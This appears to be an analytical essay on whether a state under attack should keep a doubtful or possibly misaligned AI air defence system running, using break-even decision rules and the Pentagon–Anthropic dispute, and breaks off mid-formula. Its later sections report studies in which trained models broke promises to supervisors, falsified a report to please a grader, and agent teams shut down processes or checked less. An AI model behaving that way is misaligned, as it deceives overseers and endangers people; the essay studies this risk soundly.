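# Why states under attack keep doubtful military AI running: unequal error costs and supreme emergency

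## What is the argument for keeping a doubtful system running under attack?

Many armed forces protect cities, ships and bases with air defence systems that can find, track and fire at incoming weapons with little human help, and some are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to them. Operators sometimes have reason to suspect that such a system is unreliable, meaning that it often fails at its task or fails in untested conditions. Or they may suspect that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what they intend, however competent it is. In peacetime they can switch it off and investigate, but during a war missiles may get through while they do. Some argue that a state under attack should keep a doubtful system running because the harm from switching it off is immediate and clear, while the harm from keeping it on is uncertain.

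In the winter of 2025–26, Emil Michael, under secretary for research and engineering at the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), pressed a version of this argument on Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The department already used Anthropic's model Claude on classified networks, but Anthropic's terms barred Claude from fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human taking part. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that Michael described a hypothetical attack in which hypersonic missiles were heading for American soil and Anthropic's models could stop them. He asked whether the company would refuse to help because of its limits on autonomous weapons.

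Accounts of the answer differ. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei wanted the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. People who knew the company's side said it had offered an exception for missile defence. A spokesman called the Pentagon's version "patently false" and said every draft of the contract Anthropic proposed would have let its models support missile defence. Accounts also differ on the date. Albergotti puts the exchange in early December 2025, while The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* puts it in January 2026 and describes a single intercontinental ballistic missile instead of the hypersonic ones. The earlier date is more likely, because Michael dated the meeting to early December in a declaration to the court that heard Anthropic's lawsuit.

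Michael has told the story in different ways. In a March podcast interview, All-In's *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), he said that the company had responded to the hypersonic example by offering an exception. In August he told another podcast that the answer had been "call me", and that 20 people in the room were listening. CDR Salamander (2026) printed the transcript in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*. In his court declaration he wrote that the department would have had to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to one of its red lines, but that passage doesn't mention a missile. These accounts could all be true, because the talks ran for months and each may describe a different moment.

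The argument is much the same whichever version is right, but it matters that Michael's question assumed the models could stop the missiles. That assumption leaves out the doubt that makes the choice hard. Amodei's stated reason for the limit was that the models might fail. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) granted that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but wrote that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them.

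### What automated air defence does in the time available

A radar or infrared sensor picks up an object. Software joins successive detections into a track and estimates the object's speed, height and course. It then classifies the object, partly by comparing the track with the flight profiles of known weapons and partly by sending a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. If the object looks hostile, the software predicts where it will come down, ranks it against the other threats in the raid, assigns an interceptor and computes when to launch. Afterwards the sensors check for a hit, and the battery may fire again. Crews can usually choose how much of this to automate, from a mode in which a person approves each launch to one in which the system fires unless a person stops it in time.

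Michael argues for the second mode on grounds of speed. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports the March podcast, in which he says the United States would have 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile; in August he said two minutes. A missile at Mach 5, five times the speed of sound, covers about 1.7 kilometres a second near sea level, or some 150 kilometres in 90 seconds. Detection, classification and the interceptor's flight take up some of that time, so a human operator would have only part of it. Michael added that the operator might be unable to tell by eye what to aim at, and that firing automatically would carry little risk because the engagement would take place in space. An intercontinental missile takes around half an hour to arrive, which leaves more time for human judgement, although the defender must launch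 well before it arrives.

The short window is a good reason to automate the firing but a weaker reason to leave a doubtful system on. Commanders ordinarily decide whether to trust a system before an attack or between raids, when they may have hours or days. The argument for leaving it on therefore depends on the threat returning before anyone can settle the doubt, and a 90-second missile flight does not by itself show that it will.

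### Four outcomes and two errors

A missed intercept is an incoming weapon that the defence fails to stop. A false engagement is firing on something that is not a threat, such as a friendly or civilian aircraft. The fallback is whatever defends the state once the system is off, such as manual operation or older software. A system is sound if it is both reliable and aligned. The defender can keep the system or switch it off, and the system may be sound or unsound, so there are four possible outcomes.

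| | The system is sound | The system is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep it running** | It stops most of the incoming weapons. | It causes unexpected missed intercepts or false engagements, or, if it is misaligned, acts against its operators' intentions. |
| **Switch it off** | The fallback lets through weapons that the system would have stopped. | The fallback lets some weapons through, but the state escapes the failures that the system would have caused. |

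The two errors are switching off a sound system and keeping an unsound one. They are harder to tell apart from the correct choices than the table suggests. After a commander switches the system off, weapons get past the fallback whether the system was sound or not, so the damage does not show whether switching it off was a mistake. An unsound system may still stop many missiles, so a night of successful intercepts does not prove that keeping it was right.

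Suppose commanders switch off a system that works during a campaign of raids. The harm comes with the next raid, perhaps the same night. Journalists can photograph it, and an inquiry can trace it to an order that records who gave it and when. The state also knows the probability of harm fairly well, because it counts the missiles fired at it and the share its defences stop, although it may know much less about how well the fallback would work alone.

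Keeping an unsound system running tends to leave less evidence. Nobody has to sign an order to leave it on. If the fault appears only in rare conditions, months may pass before it does any harm, and operators may mistake the first extra missed intercepts for the ordinary failures of a good defence. The probability is also harder to state, and it matters which kind of unsoundness the operators fear.

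Testers can measure unreliability. Anthropic explained in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that models like Claude draw their answers from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce two different responses, and that they sometimes give false information with confidence. Testers can run such a model many times and count the errors, but the count holds only for the conditions they tried. The company added that nobody had trained or tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. Misalignment is harder to detect this way. A competent system with the wrong goal may intercept every missile in a trial because doing so happens to serve that goal, then depart from its operators' wishes when circumstances change. A long record of successful intercepts is therefore good evidence that a system is reliable but rather poor evidence that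 it is aligned.

The contrast between the two errors is far from perfect. False engagements can be as sudden and visible as missed intercepts. The world knew within days that an American cruiser with the Aegis combat system had shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and that Patriot batteries had shot down allied aircraft in 2003. Blame for switching a system off is also harder to assign than it looks. Even a sound system misses some targets, so an inquiry can show that a commander switched it off but can seldom show that the system would have stopped the missile that hit.

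Irreversibility does not clearly favour either side, because nobody can bring back the residents of a bombed building or the passengers of a downed airliner. The decisions themselves are easier to reverse. A crew that has switched off a sound system can often switch it on again after one bad night. A crew that has kept an unsound one can also switch it off later, provided that the fallback still works and the system has not done wider damage in the meantime. A misaligned system with access to other weapons or networks might not meet those conditions, and keeping it would then be the less reversible error.

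### The argument, premise by premise

Put explicitly, the argument runs as follows.

1. (Factual) The state is under attack, and more weapons will arrive before anyone can settle the doubt about the system.
2. (Factual) If the system is sound and the state switches it off, the fallback will let through weapons that the system would have stopped, and people will die.
3. (Factual) The system is more likely sound than unsound.
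4. (Factual) If the system is unsound, keeping it through the attack will do no more harm, on average, than switching off a sound one would.
5. (Moral) A government under attack ought to choose the course with the smaller expected harm, meaning the harm of each outcome weighted by its probability.
6. (Moral) When the survival of the state is at stake, that duty overrides ordinary rules that demand proof of soundness first.
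7. Therefore the state ought to keep the system running until the attack ends or the evidence against the system grows stronger.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The argument lowers the evidence bar, the amount of evidence of soundness that a state requires before it fields a system or keeps one running. Anthropic seems to have accepted a somewhat lower bar itself. It thought its models too unreliable for autonomous weapons in general, yet according to Albergotti, Amodei repeated in February 2026 that Claude could be used to automate missile defence. Presumably the lives at stake and the small number of bystanders in an interceptor's path made the difference.

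People are most likely to overlook premise 3, that the system is probably sound. A defender usually just lacks proof that the system is unsound, and if nobody has run the tests that would expose a fault, that lack of proof is almost no evidence that the system is sound. The premise is also stronger than the argument needs, since a defender might rightly keep a system that is probably unsound if switching it off would lead to enough deaths. The exact threshold is the break-even probability, at which keeping the system and switching it off have equal expected loss.

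Premise 4 compares the sizes of the two harms. It is plausible for an unreliable point-defence gun that sometimes wastes ammunition on birds. It is less plausible for a system that could fire on airliners, and it could be badly wrong for a misaligned system with wide access to a state's weapons, because one failure might do more harm than many raids.

The expected harm in premise 5 also depends on an unstated choice about whose harm counts. Missed intercepts mostly kill the defender's own people, while false engagements may kill foreigners, so a government that gives foreign lives less weight will find the argument easier to accept. Premise 6 is needed only where a rule would forbid keeping the system running. It relies on the idea of a supreme emergency, which in just war theory is an imminent threat of disastrous defeat said to permit otherwise forbidden acts. A government may not need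 this premise if the law already provides for a waiver, which is an official decision to skip a test, review or rule that would normally apply.

The argument's premises do not mention how visible or traceable a harm is. A death is no less harmful because nobody photographs it, and a missile strike is no worse because an inquiry can trace it to someone. Differences in visibility and traceability help explain why officials may find the argument persuasive, but they do not affect whether it is sound.

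The conclusion is also narrower than what Michael wanted from Anthropic, since it covers only a defensive system and only while an attack lasts. Michael told the All-In hosts that such exceptions were no use to him because he could not predict every use the military might find for AI over the next 20 years, and he asked for permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Michael told Amodei by email that his department draws no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. That may describe military practice fairly, but the missile example depends on premise 2, the claim that people will die because a shield is down, and no such premise supports most offensive uses of AI.

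### Keeping an old system and fielding a new one

Michael's question was about fielding a new system, Golden Dome, which does not yet exist. Council on Foreign Relations' *The Golden Dome Missile Defense System, With Todd Harrison* describes it as a multi-layered defence against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. A state that declines to field a new system forgoes an improvement but keeps its present defences. Switching off a system it already relies on opens a gap in those defences, which may be wider than the one the system originally filled, because crews lose practice at manual operation and armies retire the equipment that the system replaced.

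An old system also has a record, which gives the defender some reason to think it reliable. The record covers only the weapons and tactics the system has faced, and attackers change both. Even so, the argument for keeping an old system is generally stronger than the argument for fielding a new one. A state that cites the urgency of an attack to justify fielding an untried system has to show that its existing defences are inadequate and that the new system would do better, and doubt about the new system makes the second claim harder to support.

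Claude would have been new to missile defence, but the Pentagon was already using it for intelligence analysis and operational planning. Michael told the All-In hosts that Pentagon leaders were alarmed to find how much they depended on a single supplier, and that he feared a built-in safeguard or a refusal might stop the software in the middle of a fight. That is partly a fear of misalignment as defined here, since a model that follows its developer's rules against its operators' wishes is pursuing something they do not intend. In the dispute that followed, the government chose to remove Claude, but President Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. SecurityWeek reported that American forces were using it in the war with Iran.

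## How sure should a defender be before switching a system off?

A commander can seldom be sure that a system is sound, and so must decide how much doubt to tolerate. That decision depends on how likely the system is to be unsound, and on how many people would die if the commander kept an unsound system running or switched off a sound one. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, combines these quantities in a short rule.

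Let p be the probability that the system is unsound. Let B be the daily benefit of running the system instead of the fallback if it is sound, and H the daily net harm of running it if it is unsound, both counted in lives. A defender who keeps the system makes a mistake only if it is unsound, and the mistake costs H a day. A defender who switches it off makes a mistake only if it is sound, and that mistake costs B a day. Weighting each cost by its probability gives the expected daily losses:

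- from keeping the system: p × H
- from switching it off: (1 − p) × B

Switching off is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)B. Adding pB to both sides turns this into p(B + H) > B, and dividing by B + H gives the rule:

Switch off when p > B / (B + H).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, which depends only on the ratio of H to B. It is 50% if H and B are equal and 10% if H is nine times B. The argument for keeping a doubtful system running assumes that H is no larger than B, in which case a system that is probably sound should stay on. If H is larger, the defender should sometimes switch off a system even though it is probably sound.

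Medicine has had the same threshold for almost fifty years, although it isn't widely used outside teaching. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) restate a rule from the physicians Pauker and Kassirer that a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of illness exceeds 1/(r + 1), where r is the harm of leaving a sick patient untreated divided by the harm of treating a healthy one. If switching off replaces treatment, r is H/B and the two formulas are identical. Computer security has a version too. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) assume that a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, and conclude that analysts should investigate any alert with more than a 9% chance of being real.

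### An invented example

These figures are invented. Suppose 100 weapons arrive each day, and each one that gets through kills two people. The fallback stops 80 of them and a sound system stops 90. A sound system therefore saves 20 more lives a day than the fallback, so B is 20. An unsound system stops no more weapons than the fallback, and each day it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that kills 180,000 people, so H is 180. The break-even probability is 20/200, or 10%.

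Now suppose the state is at peace and expects one day of attack in every hundred. B falls to 0.2 lives a day, but H stays at 180 because the system remains armed and could cause the accident on any day. The break-even probability falls to 0.2/180.2, or about 0.11%.

A defender who puts the chance of unsoundness at 2% should therefore switch the system off in peace and keep it on in war, even though the system and the evidence are the same. But war may also raise H. A state under attack tends to give its defences more authority to fire, load more launchers and connect more of them to the same software, and each of these increases the damage a fault could do. If H rises tenfold, the break-even probability drops to 20/1,820, or about 1.1%, and the same 2% estimate justifies switching the system off during the war.

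| Situation | B | H | Break-even probability | Expected daily loss from keeping, if p is 2% | Expected daily loss from switching off, if p is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 0.2 | 180 | 0.11% | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| War | 20 | 180 | 10% | 3.6 | 19.6 |
| War, with H ten times higher | 20 | 1,800 | 1.1% | 36 | 19.6 |

In this example, switching the system off becomes the better choice when H reaches 980, a little more than five times its peacetime value. Someone who argues that the war justifies keeping the system on is therefore assuming, usually without noticing, that the war has not made a fault more than five times as dangerous. That may be true, and war can even lower H, for instance if airlines stop flying through the area. But it depends on the particular system, and the number of incoming missiles is no evidence for it.

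H also depends on which kind of fault the defender fears. A merely unreliable system that stops 85 weapons, when a sound one would stop 90, still does better than a fallback that stops 80. If it does no other damage, H is negative and no degree of suspicion justifies switching it off. A misaligned system might intercept as well as a sound one until the day it causes the accident. Until then it would save 20 lives a day, which lowers H to 160 and raises the break-even probability to 11%.

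Few defenders could put a figure on H. Nixon and colleagues avoid the same difficulty in medicine by reversing the rule. They start from p and ask how much worse one error would have to be than the other to justify acting. The critical ratio is (1 − p)/p. For example, a woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms has about a 6% chance of developing an infection that needs treatment. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat would be at least 16 times as bad as treating needlessly, and they judge that it would not be. For a defender with a 2% suspicion that a system is unsound, the ratio is 49. The defender need only judge whether an unsound system would do more than 49 times as much harm as a sound one does good. That threshold is 980 expected deaths a day in war and about ten in peace.

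### How strong the evidence has to be

A defender's suspicion changes as evidence comes in, and signal detection theory links the break-even probability to how strong that evidence should be before the defender switches a system off. Radar researchers did much to develop the theory. A radar operator has to decide whether a blip is an aircraft or noise, and the theory separates the operator's ability to tell them apart (sensitivity) from the point at which the operator chooses to raise the alarm (the criterion). Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, apply the theory to an autonomous weapon that must distinguish targets from harmless objects. The theory applies equally well to a commander who must decide whether the weapon itself is sound.

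The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence would be if the system were unsound than if it were sound. Multiplying the odds of unsoundness before the evidence, p/(1 − p), by the likelihood ratio gives the odds afterwards. The defender should switch off when the new odds exceed B/H, which is the break-even rule written in odds. So the likelihood ratio has to exceed

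((1 − p) / p) × (B / H).

Douer and Meyer give the same expression for the best criterion, but they replace B and H with the values of hitting, missing, wrongly firing and rightly holding fire.

With a 2% suspicion in war, the threshold is 49 × 20/180, or about 5.4, so the commander should switch the system off over an anomaly in its logs only if an unsound system would be at least 5.4 times as likely as a sound one to produce it. In peace the threshold is about 0.054, so the commander should already have switched the system off, and should turn it back on only after a clean result that a sound system would be at least 18 times as likely to produce. War in effect moves the burden of proof from the people who want the system on to the people who want it off. If war also raises H tenfold, the burden moves back, but a sound system then needs to be only about twice as likely to produce the clean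 result.

Requiring less evidence before switching a system off catches more unsound systems but also shuts down more sound ones, because the test is no better at telling them apart. Suppose a test gives each system a score, and the scores of sound and unsound systems form overlapping bell curves with averages two standard deviations apart. At the wartime threshold, the commander would switch off 56% of unsound systems and 3% of sound ones. At the peacetime threshold, the commander would switch off 99% of unsound systems and about two thirds of sound ones. The wartime threshold leaves nearly half the unsound systems on, which is the right policy given the costs in the example. Only a more sensitive test would reduce both errors at once. If a misaligned system would pass the test as easily as a sound one, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 1, and the commander learns nothing from it.

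### The price of waiting

A defender who wants better evidence can switch the system off and test it. In the example, a ten-day shutdown of a sound system leads to 200 additional expected deaths in war and 2 in peace. If the system is unsound, the shutdown saves 1,800 expected lives in either case. If the defender sees a 2% chance that the system is unsound, the shutdown means a net loss of about 160 expected lives in war but a net saving of about 34 in peace, even if the testers learn nothing.

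Whether testing the system justifies the lives lost during a stand-down depends on what the defender would do with the results. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes the value of information as the benefit of learning how an uncertainty turns out before choosing. Its upper limit is the expected value of perfect information, which *How to Ease the Pain*, a guide to bringing diagnostic tests to market, calculates from the probability that the present decision is wrong and the consequences if it is. A wartime commander who keeps the system running at a 2% suspicion has a 2% chance of being wrong and loses 180 lives a day if so. Perfect knowledge would therefore save at most 3.6 lives, on average, for each day the campaign has left. A ten-day stand-down loses 200 lives if the system is sound, or 196 on average given the 98% chance that it is. Even with conclusive tests,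 the stand-down would save lives on average only in a campaign that lasted more than about 54 days. Real tests are less conclusive, so the campaign would have to be longer.

Defenders can at least avoid testing for longer than they need to. During the Second World War, Captain Garret Schuyler of the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance complained to statisticians at Columbia University about trials that fixed the number of firings in advance. According to Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, which draws on Friedman's memoirs, Schuyler thought a seasoned officer would often see after a few hundred rounds that one design was plainly better and the rest of the trial was a waste. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to stop early without making more mistakes, and published the method as *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) once it was no longer secret. After every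 observation, the tester accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, or takes another observation. *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020) reports that such tests need considerably fewer observations on average than fixed-length tests with the same error rates.

When each observation has a cost, the tester should take another only if the expected improvement in the decision is worth more than that cost. The tester should therefore continue while the probability of a hypothesis lies within a certain band, and decide once it falls outside. In Coleman's example, there are two hypotheses and either mistake causes the same loss. At the original cost per observation, the tester continues while the probability of the first hypothesis is between 0.35 and 0.57. Doubling the cost narrows the band to between 0.41 and 0.54, and reduces the average number of observations in a simulation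 from 1.40 to 1.20. If the cost is high enough, the band closes and the tester should decide at once on whatever evidence there is.

In the air defence example, standing a sound system down for a day does a hundred times as much harm in war as in peace, so a commander at war should settle for less evidence than one at peace. The narrower band means less testing before switching the system off as well as before keeping it. Officials who cite urgency as a reason to skip tests rarely add that it should also make them quicker to act on a bad result. The parallel with Wald's problem is not exact, because each observation in his problem carries the same penalty whichever hypothesis is true, whereas a stand-down loses lives if the system is sound and saves them if it is not.

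### Testing while the system runs

Standing the system down for testing leads to deaths because it removes the defence, but engineers can test while the system stays on. They can replay recorded raids to a copy of the software, or take one battery out of line at a time while the others keep firing. If the system stays on during ten days of such tests, the expected loss at a 2% suspicion is 36 lives, against 196 for the stand-down. A perfect test would then reduce the expected loss in any campaign longer than the test. The two losses are equal at a suspicion of 10%, which is again the break-even probability. The defender should test with the system on below that level and off above it.

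Sequential methods suit this kind of testing because evidence arrives raid by raid, and Wojton and colleagues cite calls to use them on autonomous systems. They also find that recent US defence testing has underused these methods, partly because test plans fix the number and conditions of trials early, and partly because scoring one trial can take longer than the gap before the next. A tester who checks the results every morning and stops testing on the first good day, without correcting for the repeated checks, will approve too many bad systems.

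In health economics, Claxton, Palmer and Longworth (2016), in *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies With, Without, or Only in Research*, set out when a health service should approve a technology while research continues and when it should limit use to the research itself. They conclude that limiting use to research can be right even for a technology that looks worth its cost, and even where research could continue after approval, if approval commits money or opportunities that nobody can recover. A state makes that kind of commitment when it scraps its old radars or lets crews forget how to work them. Testing a system during live use is therefore a good substitute for switching it off only while the state still has the older equipment and crews who can operate it.

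Live use also yields less evidence than it seems to. In the example, an unsound system has a 97% chance of getting through a month without an accident, so an accident-free month should lower a 2% suspicion that the system is unsound only to about 1.94%. The defender would need about eight years without an accident to bring that suspicion below the peacetime threshold of 0.11%.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who has seen only failure-free runs. The inputs may all have been easy ones, and ruling that out by testing alone may take an infeasible number of tests. An air defence crew has this problem when an attacker sends the same drones along the same routes each night. A few early failures can help the assessor, because they show that the runs were not all alike. Yet *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections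 of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) identifies cases in which, after a single failure, no amount of failure-free running can restore the required confidence. Whether a failure helps or rules out that confidence depends on what the assessor had good reason to believe before the tests began.

### Unknown probabilities, rare disasters and foreign deaths

A defender is right to demand less evidence of soundness in war than in peace whenever the attack raises B by a larger factor than it raises H. This partly supports the argument for keeping doubtful systems on, and the condition probably holds for simple defensive weapons in many wars. Applying it to a particular AI system is harder because the defender has to supply values for p and H.

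Suppose that one adviser puts p at 0.5% and another at 20%. The disagreement does not matter in peace, because both figures are far above the 0.11% threshold, but in war they fall on opposite sides of the 10% threshold. If the commander weights the advisers equally, the average is 10.25% and the rule narrowly favours switching off, but trusting the first adviser slightly more would reverse the answer. For misaligned AI, such estimates rest mostly on judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues that a small chance of a very large disaster is enough to demand attention, accepts that the probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, but replies that there is no alternative to using them when doing nothing is itself one of the options. That seems right, including for a commander under attack, but it does not justify treating an estimate as more certain than the judgement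 behind it.

The numbers may also depend on each other. *The threshold model revisited*, a paper on the medical rule, distinguishes cases where probabilities and outcomes are independent from cases where they are not. They may well be dependent in air defence, because an attack severe enough to make B large may also push the system into untested conditions and so raise p.

When H is enormous but rare, engineers may calculate a tiny chance of disaster, but Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that this figure holds only if the calculation is right. Suppose a safety analysis puts the daily chance of the accident at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is flawed and the true figure is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Checking the sums more carefully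 within the same analysis would hardly change the overall chance.

If H is large enough, however, almost any suspicion exceeds the break-even probability. An expected harm of 20 million lives a day would require the defender in the example to switch off at a suspicion of one in a million. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, in which anyone can win an argument by describing a terrible enough outcome. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people give for disaster from AI are far from tiny. That answer concerns advanced AI in general and does not apply to a system that controls only a few interceptors. Those who want to keep the system on can inflate B in the same way, by claiming that the state will perish without it. When both sides claim enormous losses, the result depends on the ratio of two numbers that neither side can defend.

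The rule also doesn't settle whose lives count in B and H. Douer and Meyer note that the values in their formula may be set by the operators, the designers or the organisation that deploys the weapon. They don't mention the people who live under the weapon's flight path. Suppose that nine tenths of the people killed in the example's accident would be citizens of a neighbouring country. A government that counted only its own dead would put H at 18 and keep the system running until it put the probability that the system was unsound above 53%. The neighbours gain nothing from the interceptions and would suffer 162 of the 180 expected deaths a day if the system were unsound, so their break-even probability is zero.

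## How well is the risk from misaligned military AI known?

The break-even rule needs an estimate of p, the probability that a system is unsound, which includes the chance that it is misaligned. Those who argue for keeping a doubtful system on treat that chance as diffuse and speculative, and give it little weight. Misalignment is no longer merely speculative for AI models in general, since researchers have measured misaligned behaviour in controlled experiments. The chance that a particular weapon is misaligned is still speculative, because the experiments used coding and office tasks and their results don't provide a probability for an interceptor battery.

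The evidence also applies to some systems far more than to others. Much of the older air defence software follows rules engineers wrote by hand, so a defender who doubts it mainly has to worry that it is unreliable. Misalignment is a more serious worry with models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program called the grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Claude, which the Pentagon used for planning, is one such model.

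### Models that learn to please the grader

A model may learn to do its task, or it may learn to do whatever the grader rewards. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart, developed at OpenAI and the AI evaluator Apollo Research. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, about what the grader and another party liked. For one copy, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. If each copy then uses the quotation marks it was told the grader prefers, the model is following the grader. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies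 had no behaviour to imitate.

The researchers checked the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, the users and the leadership respectively. It identified the right party for all three on short programming problems. On the other three sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

They then applied it to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later snapshots sided with the grader more often, while their choices between the other parties changed little. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and breaking it to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

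| Snapshot | If it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | If it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot was mostly honest when it expected honesty to score well. The pattern was the same in a second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report.

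This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a model with the wrong goal, but it comes from one training run and from short tasks. The trend was weaker and less certain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, which found no effect. That was a project for a training course, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result may only mean that the model did not absorb the invented documents. The result is still a reason not to assume that every model trained with reinforcement learning becomes a reward-seeker. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" and worries more about future ones.

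Researchers have also begun to explain why a trait can spread when no one meant to reward it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, it gives the change in a trait's average level over one round of selection:

change = (covariance of trait and score) / (average score).

In an invented example, a model reasons about its grader in 30% of its attempts. Those attempts score 0.6 on average, and the rest score 0.5. The overall average is 0.53 and the covariance is 0.021, so the share of attempts with this reasoning rises by about 4 percentage points in one round, to 34%. After ten rounds it is 73%, because attempts with the reasoning score slightly better, even though the grader never rewards the reasoning itself.

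In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues set out a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make traits more common. They predict that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. An earlier, simpler mathematical model in *Physics of RL* supported the same prediction. If they are right, training a defence system on many kinds of raid, sensor and weather may make it more likely to seek reward, even though such training is the obvious remedy for failures in unfamiliar conditions. In combat nothing scores the system, and Højmark and colleagues argue that a reward-seeker is least predictable when no one is grading it.

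### Teams of agents

A defence network may use separate AI agents to track objects, classify them and assign interceptors. Testing each agent alone could then understate the risk. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues compared teams of AI agents with single agents on two software tasks and ten consulting tasks. All the agents had already gone through alignment training, but the teams acted less safely than the single agents. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored or deflected problems. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

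Weapons designers, unlike a consulting team, can write ordinary software that blocks every launch until the system has queried for friendly aircraft and received no reply, so no agent can leave that check to another. This works only for checks that designers think of in advance.

Agents can also interfere with each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated four settings in which several users shared a resource, such as a budget. In all four, group outcomes were worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Batteries that draw on one stock of interceptors would be in a similar position. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in single agents might compound into failures of the whole system. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese summary of that research, reports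 that more capable agents with conflicting goals quickly locked accounts and shut down processes before working out the source of the conflict. A commander who puts p at 2% for each agent therefore cannot assume that it is 2% for the network.

### How war might raise the risk

People can lose control to AI without an AI system seizing power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose some of it to AI that is far less capable than a superintelligence. By that definition, a state loses some control of its airspace whenever its defences stop doing what its commanders intend.

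Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, describe three ways war could make such losses more likely or worse. They study civil wars, proxy wars and every other kind of war except those between great powers. Their scope includes wars between a great power and a weaker state, so it would include the American war with Iran.

- **Hasty deployment.** Time pressure and scarce resources push combatants to field AI systems before making them safe.
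- **Wider permissions.** In a long war, a state that is short of capable staff may let AI systems take over intelligence, coordination and decisions, which gives a misaligned system more information and power.
- **Harder detection.** Combatants who expect a decisive advantage commit themselves early, and the mix of AI and human agents makes failures harder to notice, trace and stop.

In the break-even rule, haste raises p and wider permissions raise H, the daily harm from an unsound system. Slow detection leaves that system running longer. With the invented H of 180 expected deaths a day, a fault caught after three days leads to 540 expected deaths, and one caught after 30 days leads to 5,400. Together these effects could offset the wartime rise in B, the daily benefit of a sound system.

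Kempkey and colleagues also give a counterargument to each of their points. The effect of haste depends on how much safety measures reduce speed and capability, and on whether that loss outweighs armed forces' preference for reliable and predictable systems. War may well strengthen this preference, because crews can die when their own weapons malfunction. Emil Michael showed the same concern when he worried that Claude might refuse an order in the middle of a fight, although American forces kept using the model. Wider permissions matter less if AI assists human staff instead of replacing them, and better monitoring by AI may make failures easier to see.

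They call the whole hypothesis "the most speculative" of the three in their paper. The other two are that such wars make great-power war more likely and terrorism more harmful. For those two, they multiply several factors, such as the rate of attempts and the chance of success, but they thought even rough parameters for loss of control would be falsely precise. The hypothesis also assumes that combatants other than great powers obtain highly capable AI. It gives a commander reasons to expect p and H to rise in war, but no estimate of how much.

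### Why a clean record settles so little

Commanders might hope that experience will supply the missing number. Suppose a system has a constant daily chance q of a serious failure. Its chance of running for n days without one is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would have produced a failure more than 95% of the time. Setting (1 − q)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving gives

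q ≈ 3/n,

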